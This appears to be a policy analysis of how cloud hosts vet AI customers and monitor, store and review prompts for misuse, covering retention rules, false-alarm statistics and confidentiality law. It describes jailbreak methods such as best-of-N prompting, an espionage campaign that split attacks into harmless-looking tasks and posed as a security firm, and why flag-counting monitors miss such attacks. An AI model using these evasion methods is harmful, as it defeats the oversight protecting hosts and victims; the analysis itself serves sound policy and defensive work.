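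The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule on its proposed identity checks when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. The proposal also rested on a cybersecurity order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis. But in December 2026 Microsoft was still asking the government to make such checks mandatory, which suggests the proposal never became a general requirement.

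In November 2026 the government turned to export controls instead. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

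This is the gap Egan and Heim identified three years earlier, and the rule falls short of the blanket ban they opposed. The rule makes customer records more important for hosts outside the US too. A data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, can hardly tell whether it needs a licence unless it knows which of its customers are Chinese and how much computing they use, and it can find out both without reading their prompts.

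Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), told a Senate hearing that the law should require developers to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content". On 8 December 2026 he again called for customer checks and asked Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027. Cloud companies would have to screen customers that develop AI on their machines and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

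Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that providers identify anyone who obtains frontier-scale computing or special access to high-risk capabilities, and establish who ultimately controls that access. After the contract starts, providers would also watch for signs that someone has compromised the account, evaded the rules or seriously misused the service. On raw machines, a host could look for a compromised account in its login records. Serious misuse is harder to recognise from metadata, as the example of the hospital and the gang shows.

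Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from compulsory government testing, to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. Smith presented customer checks as an extra layer of protection for these models. This makes some sense, because when a customer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the host is the only other company involved. But the checks in Microsoft's plan begin at frontier-scale computing, and a capable open-weight model can run on far less.

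### Cost, privacy and lost foreign business

Critics of the 2024 proposal, including a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, argued that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make US cloud companies less competitive. In reply, Heim and colleagues defended only a narrower scheme for frontier AI, which would cover just a few hosts and customers, with workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each. An identity check costs very little by comparison, and hosts already hold most of the records.

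This works well for the hospital, which would never notice the scheme, but less well for a small cloud company that wants to rent out a large cluster. Microsoft already has staff to investigate customers and monitor accounts, while a new rival would have to hire its own. Endicott (2026) wrote in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* that Microsoft's campaign looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Heim and colleagues recognised that regulation could entrench the largest hosts, and suggested that public bodies help develop open-source tools for the checks. Such tools would lower the cost of counting operations, but probably not the cost of investigating a customer's owners.

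The largest hosts have a conflict of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also runs its own models in its own data centres. Such a host would be checking a company whose success it profits from, or checking itself. Heim and colleagues suggested outside inspections and whistleblower protection in these cases, and perhaps limits on the partnerships.

On privacy, they replied that the records mostly describe companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protect individuals. This is fairly true of a frontier developer's processor-hours, but less true of login records, which show when and where a particular doctor or analyst was working. A host would need those login records to spot a stolen account. The legal position is harder still when a US host collects records on European customers for the US government, because the EU's highest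 court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the US.

One objection is that customers will move to countries with fewer checks, taking the riskiest projects with them, and some foreign customers already distrust US hosts. Heim and colleagues accept that a scheme confined to the US would have this weakness. They suggest that a host could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of the US government. They point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, as a model for wider agreement. The US could also sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the checks, much as it makes access to its banking system depend on those standards. Heim and colleagues warn that this could badly hurt US chip makers, and it would work only while the US and its allies make the best chips.

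## Reading and storing prompts and outputs to detect misuse

The hospital and the fraud gang in the earlier example had matching bills and traffic, and only the content of their messages distinguished them. A managed platform's software already processes those messages to answer them, so the host can check them for misuse at the same time. Since June 2026, customers have argued mostly about whether anyone keeps a copy, for how long, and who may open it.

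### From a flag to an email

Suppose a doctor is treating a 20-kilogram child who has just swallowed pesticide, and asks an agent on Foundry how much of it would kill a child of that weight. Microsoft runs the prompt and the answer through a classifier, a program trained to recognise kinds of harmful text, which assigns a category and a severity. A separate filter may refuse the request immediately, but abuse monitoring looks for patterns over time, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. One question about a pesticide should barely raise the score, but repeated attempts at a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get round a model's safety rules, raise it a good deal.

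If the pattern looks bad enough, the system may select a sample of the prompts and answers for another check. A language model usually checks the sample, and Microsoft stores nothing for this. If the model is unsure or out of service, an authorised employee may read the sample instead, and Microsoft keeps a copy for that purpose. The employee must use a locked-down computer, get a team manager's approval and look up each item by its request number.

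Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem before Microsoft restricts the account, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

Under this system, Microsoft's software scans every prompt and answer but stores only those it flags. For Anthropic's most capable models, Amazon and Google instead store every prompt and answer, then search the stored record for misuse.

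### How the three hosts compare

The table covers the main arrangements in late 2026. Google's ordinary models have their own column because Google applies different rules to them.

| | Microsoft, for models it sells directly | Amazon Bedrock | Google's ordinary models | Claude Fable and newer GPT models on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host stores | Samples of flagged content | Nothing for Claude Opus 4.8; everything for Fable | Prompts, after a classifier finds suspicious activity | All prompts and answers |
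| How long | Up to 30 days (2025 figure) | Up to 30 days for Fable | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who may read it | Microsoft staff, after a flag | AWS staff, where the developer requires review | Google staff, after a flag | Google staff, "as necessary" |
| Where it is | The customer's chosen geography | The region that processed the request | The customer's chosen region | The customer's chosen region |
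| Who can avoid storage | Approved customers | Accounts that AWS approves with the developer, model by model | Customers with a negotiated master agreement | Projects that the developer approves |

Microsoft's figure comes from an employee, Singh (2025), who was answering a question on the company's help forum (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

Exemptions depend more on the customer's relationship with the host than on how sensitive the work is. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from prompt logging on its ordinary models, so only customers on its standard online terms are subject to it. Microsoft considers exemptions only for customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. A large hospital group would probably meet both companies' conditions, but a two-doctor practice probably would not, even though it owes its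 patients the same confidentiality.

The hosts also differ in where they store prompts and outputs. Bedrock can send a request to another region that has spare capacity, and AWS then stores the Fable record in the region that answered. If a hospital in Ireland lets Bedrock route its requests to Sweden, its patients' details may be stored in Sweden for a month. Under its "Global" option, Microsoft may process a prompt almost anywhere, but it stores the copy in the geography the customer chose. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, Microsoft's reviewers also work there.

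AWS reserves the right to review any Fable request, whether or not a classifier has flagged it. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* is similarly loose. Under it, the customer instructs Google to store content in logs outside the customer's own account and to review it with software or, where necessary, people. An administrator accepts these terms once for each project by clicking through a web page. Google does not encrypt the logs with the customer's own keys, so a hospital that withdrew its key would block Google's access to its stored files but not to the logs.

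A customer exempt from abuse monitoring may still have its content stored for other reasons. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several features that do this. For example, if a home-care agency lets its AI agent use Google Maps to plan visits, Google keeps the prompts and any context sent with them, which could include patients' addresses, for 30 days to help it debug the service. The agency cannot turn this off, even if it is exempt from abuse monitoring.

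### Images of child abuse

OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention and whatever terms the customer negotiates. A person reviews the flagged images. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

Amazon makes the same exception in its service for customised versions of its own models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes a system in which nobody reviews prompts or answers and AWS does not store them, but AWS may still scan images. If it finds apparent child sexual abuse material, it blocks the request and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that collects such reports.

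AWS says it may use hash matching or a classifier to detect abuse images. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it seldom flags an innocent photograph. A classifier can also detect new abuse images, but it is more likely to make mistakes. Paediatric wards and child-protection doctors photograph children's injuries as part of their work, and a classifier could mistake some of those photographs for abuse. A hospital that sends such images to a model shouldn't promise families that no outsider will ever see them.

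The exception is narrow because it relies on the image itself being the offence. A host can detect the image from one request, without keeping the innocent requests around it. Whether text about pesticides or computer networks is harmful usually depends on who is asking and what they do next, so one request usually won't reveal misuse.

### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Before June 2026, AWS guaranteed Bedrock customers that it would not share their prompts with the companies that had trained the models. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), this guarantee got Bedrock through many customers' legal and security reviews.

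Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is offered only to approved partners. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on every cloud the same day, with Anthropic itself holding the retained data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) noted that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, though only for traffic to these models. On Bedrock, a setting called "provider_data_share" permitted the sharing, and AWS warned customers that their data would leave its security boundary once they turned it on.

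AWS gave security teams no notice of the setting. Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, pointed out that it went live in the same minute as the models. He also found that AWS logged changes to it separately from ordinary Bedrock events. A programmer with the right permissions could therefore have started sending a hospital's prompts to Anthropic without triggering the hospital's usual alerts. AWS provided a way to block the setting across a whole organisation but didn't announce it prominently.

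PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, citing other outlets, reported that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy. Microsoft was selling the model to Foundry customers at the time.

On 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to cut off both models because of a US export-control order, so the first period of sharing lasted three days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a request from the Tokyo region failed that afternoon, with a message that the retention mode "default" was not available for the model. The tester could not determine the cause, but AWS sets retention separately for each region, and an unconfigured region uses the default.

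With Fable 5.1, at the end of August, AWS moved the review to its own staff under a new setting called "aws_review". Mitchell (2026) reported the new arrangement on 8 September in *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform*. Customers who had left the old sharing setting on didn't need to do anything, because AWS no longer shares content under it.

| Date in 2026 | Who held a Bedrock customer's Fable content |
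|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anthropic, for 30 days |
| 12 to 30 June | No new content; Anthropic still held the first three days' record |
| From 1 July | Anthropic, according to AWS's documentation at the time |
| By 8 September | AWS, for up to 30 days, without sharing it |

Which company handles the retained data depends on the platform. AWS also sells a product called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data itself, so two hospitals that both buy Fable through AWS could have their records held by different companies. On Foundry, Fable runs only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft's promise to pass nothing to developers covers the models it sells directly, which do not include Claude.

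Anthropic and Google contradict each other on whether Anthropic receives retained content from Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that retained content stays with Google. Google Cloud still tells customers that they must share Fable 5 content with Anthropic, though it doesn't repeat the instruction for Fable 5.1 or 5.2. Google may not have updated that paragraph. A bank should still get the answer in writing, because it has to list everyone who processes its clients' data.

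Anthropic has also softened the rule itself, and now lets some eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work. This is a temporary step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that can keep the monitoring records in the customer's own cloud. In August OpenAI previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, which would look for abuse across sessions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026).

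### Does detection need stored content?

Anthropic's argument for the rule starts from a claim that is hard to dispute, that serious misuse spreads over many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. Others are state espionage and data extortion, which can take weeks.

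The argument also depends on the assumption that individual requests can look innocent. Someone breaking into a company might ask a model to list the computers on a network, explain an error message and write a script that copies files. IT departments make the same requests every day. The assumption holds for enough kinds of misuse to matter, but not for all of them, since a request for help with making a nerve agent looks bad by itself.

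The host must therefore store some information about requests, because software that keeps nothing from a request after answering it cannot connect it with the next one.

The host's need to store the content is much less obvious. It could keep only the classifier's results, recording the account, time, category and severity. AWS does roughly that for the customised Amazon models described above. It uses classifier metrics to spot recurring behaviour and then asks the customer for an explanation. Microsoft likewise keeps checking exempt customers automatically without storing their prompts.

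Stored flags would work well against best-of-N jailbreaking, Anthropic's own example. If an attacker sends 300 versions of a forbidden prompt in an afternoon and the classifier catches 280, a counter will show 280 flags, and the provider can see that something is wrong without having stored earlier prompts.

Counts of flagged requests would not help detect the break-in. If each request looks innocent, the classifier flags none of them, and the count stays at zero however long the attack goes on. A reviewer or a more capable model would have to read the requests together to recognise the attack.

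The best reason for keeping content is probably that a host can search it later for misuse its classifiers missed. According to Classmethod's account of the June suspension, which is based on Anthropic's own, researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. With 30 days of stored content, it could also run that classifier on old traffic to find out whether anyone had already used the technique. Stored flags alone wouldn't allow this, because they record only what the old classifier detected.

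Reading the content can also clear an innocent customer. A reviewer who sees only "chemical weapons, 14 flags" cannot tell whether the prompts came from a hospital's poisons ward or from someone planning to poison people. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when it performs no human review. Forrester lists fewer false positives among Anthropic's stated aims for the retained data. A hospital that lets its provider see only flags therefore keeps its content private, but it must then show that the flagged use was legitimate, and it needs its own logs to do that.

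There are options in between. For Claude models that run on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic keeps flagged content there and copies only scores, identifiers and billing data to its own systems. Google uses "anonymized shingles" for a specialised cybersecurity version of Gemini 4. In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words that a computer can compare to find near-identical texts. Comparing them might detect best-of-N jailbreaking without a readable copy of each prompt, but probably could not reveal the purpose of a dozen quite different requests.

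The argument for retention is weakest where it moves from keeping some content to keeping every customer's content for 30 days. Google Cloud set the limit at 60 days in an earlier version of its addendum and now sets it at 30. It can keep suspicious prompts to its ordinary models for 90 days. Its terms give no reason for any of these figures. A patient attacker can also spread an attack over more than a month.

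Anthropic's exemptions weaken this step further. If some vetted companies can use Fable with zero retention, Anthropic does not treat storage as essential for all of them. It can reply that it exempts only customers it considers low-risk, and only for internal use. But an attacker could use a login stolen from one of these customers, and would have good reason to choose a company whose prompts are not stored.

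The September change gave hospitals some confidentiality, but it also made it harder for Anthropic to "zoom out" across many requests, which was its reason for the rule. AWS now holds the content from Bedrock and Anthropic holds the content from its own service, so if an attacker uses accounts on both, neither company has all the prompts. They could compare account details and flags, which may be enough to start an investigation, but if it is, requiring the content is harder to justify.

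### How many innocent accounts a classifier flags

Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms at the scale of a cloud platform. Suppose a host has 100,000 accounts that each send 100 requests a day, all of them innocent, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests:

100,000 × 100 × 0.001 = 10,000 false flags a day

If a person spent two minutes on each wrongly flagged message, the host would need about 330 hours of reading a day, or more than 40 full-time reviewers reading only the private messages of innocent people. Hosts therefore count the flags on each account and review only accounts with many.

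An average account sends 3,000 requests in a 30-day month and collects about 3 false flags. Suppose the host investigates any account with 10 or more. When many independent events each have a small chance of happening, the Poisson formula gives the probability of getting exactly k of them. With an average of 3, it is:

P(k) = e^(−3) × 3^k / k!

The results for 10 and above add up to about 0.11%, so the host would wrongly flag about 110 of its 100,000 accounts each month. That is fewer than 4 a day, which a small team could handle.

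The number of innocent accounts investigated depends heavily on how many flags trigger an investigation. With a threshold of 5, the formula gives 18%, or about 18,000 innocent accounts a month.

If 10 criminal accounts that average 20 flags a month are added, nearly all of them will pass the threshold of 10, and the host will have about 120 marked accounts, of which about 10 are guilty. An investigator who opened one at random would have roughly a 1 in 12 chance of finding a criminal. That may be enough to justify a closer look, but it would be a terrible reason to cut off a hospital. A spy whose requests all look innocent would collect about 3 flags a month, the same as an innocent account, and is unlikely to be marked.

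False alarms are more common in some kinds of work than others, whereas the estimates above assume that they fall at random, with the same chance for every request. A toxicology ward routinely asks about lethal doses, and a classifier that misreads one such question will tend to misread the next. If it wrongly flags 2% of the ward's requests, the ward gets 60 flags a month and passes the threshold of 10 in about five days. A bank's fraud team has the same problem because it pastes phishing messages into the model to analyse them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team gets 30 flags a month and is almost certain to be marked.

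The average false-alarm rate would not show this. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 accounts belong to teams like the toxicology ward, with the 2% rate, while the rest stay at 0.1%. The overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, but the host now wrongly flags about 610 accounts a month instead of 110, and about 500 of them belong to the specialist teams. The host could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% while wrongly flagging nearly all of the specialist teams' accounts.

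AI agents make the errors cluster even more because they usually send their earlier work back to the model at each step. If a patient's notes mention a nerve agent and the AI agent takes 12 steps to prepare a treatment plan, the classifier may flag the same notes 12 times, so one patient could push the ward over the monthly threshold in an afternoon.

A host could instead compare each account with its own past, so that 60 flags would be normal for the ward but alarming for an accountant. This would remove most of the false alarms, but someone who stole the ward's login could then ask about poisons without standing out. The host could also count flags per case rather than per request, which would solve the agent problem with little downside.

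The 0.1% rate in the example is an assumption, and the real rate for Fable may be higher. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 passed fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model over safety concerns. Forrester reported that Anthropic had tuned the system cautiously and expected it to catch some harmless requests. The 5% figure is not comparable with the 0.1% rate, because a session can contain many requests and some of the concerns must have been justified. But AWS listed health, biology and chemistry among the subjects that could trigger the switch, and hospitals can hardly avoid those subjects.

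### What monitoring has caught

Developers have published more cases of misuse than hosts have. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier to detect this kind of activity.

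Three months later Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, including banks and government agencies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. This is the best public evidence that single requests can look innocent. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent.

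In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a host that judged each account alone could easily have missed the pattern. Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, among other signs. The case supports the claim that misuse spreads across accounts, but it also shows how much a company can learn from metadata.

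OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. Microsoft, a hosting provider, announced in January 2025 that it was suing a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful content. An attacker posing as a legitimate customer is the threat that hospitals and banks have most reason to fear.

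These reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what share of it, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. A developer that reports 40 networks may have found nearly all of them or a small fraction. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the evidence because it consists of private prompts. The companies don't publish how many innocent customers they flagged, which is the figure most relevant to a customer such as a toxicology ward.

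Detection may also come late. The extortionist had attacked at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic published the case, and banning the account did not recover their data.

The reports are even weaker evidence for the June rule. Anthropic caught the extortionist, the spies and the copying campaigns before the rule existed, when customers with zero-retention agreements could still use its best public models without leaving a record. To justify storing those customers' prompts, it would need to show that serious misuse was going undetected in their accounts, or that thieves were using their logins and only stored content could expose them. In explaining the rule, Anthropic names espionage and extortion as threats but gives no such case. Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards and reported the flaw that led the US government to act.

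## Confidentiality duties and monitoring records kept by the customer

Customers who objected to Anthropic's June rule had at least three worries. Some did not want anyone at the host to read their data. Others expected that nobody would read it, but feared that a stored copy could leak or that a court could demand it. Some had already promised their own clients that no copy existed, so even an encrypted copy that nobody opened would break that promise.

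A measure that addresses one concern may not address another. Replacing human reviewers with software does not stop a thief from stealing the stored copy. If the customer encrypts the copy with its own key, it is useless to a thief, but a law firm that told its clients "no AI company keeps your documents" may still have told them something false. The legal duties behind these concerns also differ, and some are less strict than customers and vendors suggest.

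### What the duties require

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows a US hospital to send patient data to a host that signs a business associate agreement, a contract in which the host promises to protect the data, limit its use and report breaches. The host is then directly answerable to the federal government for security.

The US Department of Health and Human Services explained in 2016 guidance that a cloud company is still a business associate even if it stores only encrypted patient records and has no key to them. The company could still lose or corrupt the records, or make them unavailable when a doctor needs them. So a hospital that keeps its monitoring records on AWS under its own key still needs an agreement with AWS.

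Encryption does have one large legal benefit. A hospital normally has to tell patients when a thief steals their records, but not if the records were properly encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key.

HIPAA allows a host to keep patient data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a HIPAA arrangement under which the company may retain such data with safeguards such as encryption and access controls. A hospital that uses this arrangement does not also need zero retention. The two arrangements cover different features. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can qualify for zero retention but falls outside the HIPAA arrangement. Anthropic's software rejects most requests that use features the HIPAA arrangement doesn't cover, but if the hospital has only zero retention, such a request may succeed, and a programmer there could take the response as proof that it was safe to send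 patient data.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers from disclosure in court. In the US, a client can lose it by sharing the communication with an outsider. Law firms have kept email and documents in the cloud for years, generally without loss of privilege, because their suppliers help them do their work and owe them confidentiality. This reasoning is harder to apply to a host's employee who opens a privileged memo to look for misuse, because that employee is checking up on the firm rather than helping with its work.

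In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect the exchanges and disclose them to others. The defendant had used a consumer product without his lawyers' direction, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a law firm with an enterprise contract. It still gives such a firm a good reason to want terms under which the provider's staff cannot view its exchanges.

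Banks and listed companies handle inside information, meaning facts that would move a share price if made public. EU law requires a listed company, and those acting for it, to keep a list of everyone working for them who has access to such facts. If a bank asks a model to check a draft takeover agreement and a reviewer at the host reads it, the bank cannot list that reviewer without knowing their name, and cannot stop them from buying shares. Screening by a classifier is much less risky for the bank because it doesn't show the agreement to a person who could trade on it.

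The EU's GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If it uses the data for its own purposes, the law treats it as a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal grounds, which are hard to find for health data. When a hospital uses Claude, the hospital is normally the controller. The processor is AWS if the hospital uses Bedrock, and Anthropic if it uses Anthropic's own service or Foundry.

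Misuse monitoring fits this rule awkwardly because the hospital wants help with prescriptions, while Anthropic wants to find spies and extortionists. AWS treats the hospital's choice of setting as an instruction, which seems reasonable where the hospital also benefits, for example when monitoring exposes a stolen login. But Anthropic chose the purpose of the monitoring and the 30-day period. European regulators look at who actually makes those decisions, whatever the contract calls the parties, so I doubt the wording of a setting would settle a dispute.

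The GDPR protects personal data, which a company's trade secrets may not contain, and it lets a processor store personal data on valid instructions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the law when it reports that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more accurate in calling storage by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

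A customer's promises to its own clients can be stricter than any of these laws. Customers told Anthropic that if they took on another company to store their data, they had to notify all their clients and update contracts. A bank could satisfy every regulator and still breach its contract with a client if that contract listed the companies that would hold the client's data and Anthropic was not among them.

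### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit in New York shows how little control a customer has over a copy that somebody else keeps. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase.

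The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and businesses that used OpenAI's API on standard terms. Those businesses had expected OpenAI to delete their prompts after 30 days, but it now had to keep them indefinitely because of a dispute that didn't involve them. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were also unaffected.

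OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names would do little to protect a law firm's clients, because the facts of an unannounced merger can identify the companies involved.

This is probably the best argument against the June rule from a customer's point of view, because a judge can override the host's promise of a 30-day limit.

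If the customer holds the records instead, the legal demand goes to the customer. If the kidney patient sues the hospital over the wrong antibiotic dose, the patient's lawyers can ask for the agent's prompts and outputs, and once the hospital expects a lawsuit it must stop deleting any that are relevant. If the hospital had used zero retention and left its own logging off, there might have been nothing to find. The hospital is better placed than OpenAI was, because it hears of the demand first and can object on its own patients' behalf. But its opponents can also use the records against it, which helps the injured patient.

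### How customers reacted

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

Microsoft reportedly limited its own employees' use of Fable 5. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) attributed the limit to concern about customer data and confidential information passing through the model. By August, Microsoft and the data company Databricks were testing OpenAI's rival system, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cited.

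Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes how some companies limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks. The companies feared that AI developers would train models on their intellectual property, although Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not do this by default under enterprise contracts. Unlike a chip maker deciding about its own designs, a hospital has no right to take that risk with its patients' records.

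These accounts of Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir are second-hand, whereas the banks commented directly, though in Anthropic's own announcement. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on a replacement for the rule. They set out who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could cover, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, said the result gave the bank "exactly what we asked for".

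According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, these customers had objected only to who did the review, never to review itself. That is believable for big banks, which already watch their own staff for insider dealing and have people cleared to read the results, but it may not be true of everyone. Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic had consulted a self-selected group of large buyers, and a small law firm with no security team might have asked for something else.

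The change helped smaller customers less. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise programme. By default, nobody on Anthropic's staff can read these subscribers' stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These controls do a good deal to prevent casual snooping, but they don't help a clinic that has promised its patients there is no copy, because Anthropic still stores the conversations.

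### Two systems that leave the records with the customer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters an example of the misuse such a system should catch. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

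Suppose those two conversations take place at a bank that uses Fable 5.2 under Anthropic's system. The model answers each request as usual. Software then writes the prompt and the answer to the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's key, and after the transfer neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. An automated checker reads a rolling window of this stored traffic. If it connects the two conversations, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the bank's security team imports into the program it uses for other alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team opens the bank's own records to see what the employee asked. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this process.

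OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar process, except that OpenAI's staff do not see the content even after a flag. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer can choose to send OpenAI some of its records to support an appeal.

| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
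|---|---|---|
| Status | Preview with early customers in August 2026 | Public beta since November 2026, for eligible organisations |
| Where the content sits | The customer's infrastructure; OpenAI's storage as a planned option | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| Who runs the checker | OpenAI's automated systems; the preview does not give their location | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude |
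| What the developer receives | Category and severity | Not clearly stated |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic's system had entered public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS and Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft's Foundry. OpenAI promised to start rolling out its system and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether it did either, and neither a launch announcement nor the paper was easy to find in early December. A bank considering OpenAI's system should ask for the paper first, because the August preview leaves out most of what the bank's engineers would need to check.

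In both designs, the provider's or the cloud company's software still handles readable content even though the customer holds the keys, because the model has to read the prompt and the checker has to read the stored copy. The customer's key protects the copy in storage, and the customer can later cut off access to it by withdrawing the key.

Of the three worries, the designs largely address the one about human readers, because lawyers and bankers can review their own alerts and no outsider sees the takeover agreement. The risk of a leak moves from the provider to the customer, which helps a bank with a strong security team more than a small clinic that might leave its storage folder open to the internet. Customers can truthfully tell their clients that no AI company keeps their documents, but not that nobody keeps a record, since the customer does.

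Customers also lose some features in exchange for confidentiality. In September Anthropic told them that the new controls would not change the model's behaviour, price or usage limits. But Anthropic also says that a customer that encrypts its records with its own key can no longer use structured outputs with Fable. This feature makes the model fill in a fixed template, such as the drug, dose and timing of a prescription. A hospital whose pharmacy software expects that template would have to rebuild part of its agent. Customers on the new system also lose batch processing, which handles large numbers of requests together, and Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

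Storing the records is cheap. A bank that sends 10,000 requests a day, each with 200 kilobytes of text, would fill about 60 gigabytes in 30 days. At typical cloud prices of two or three cents per gigabyte, that costs less than two dollars a month, plus charges for reading and moving the data. Staffing is the larger expense, because a hospital that used to rely on the host to investigate alerts must now have its own staff available at all hours to do it.

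### When the customer is the wrongdoer

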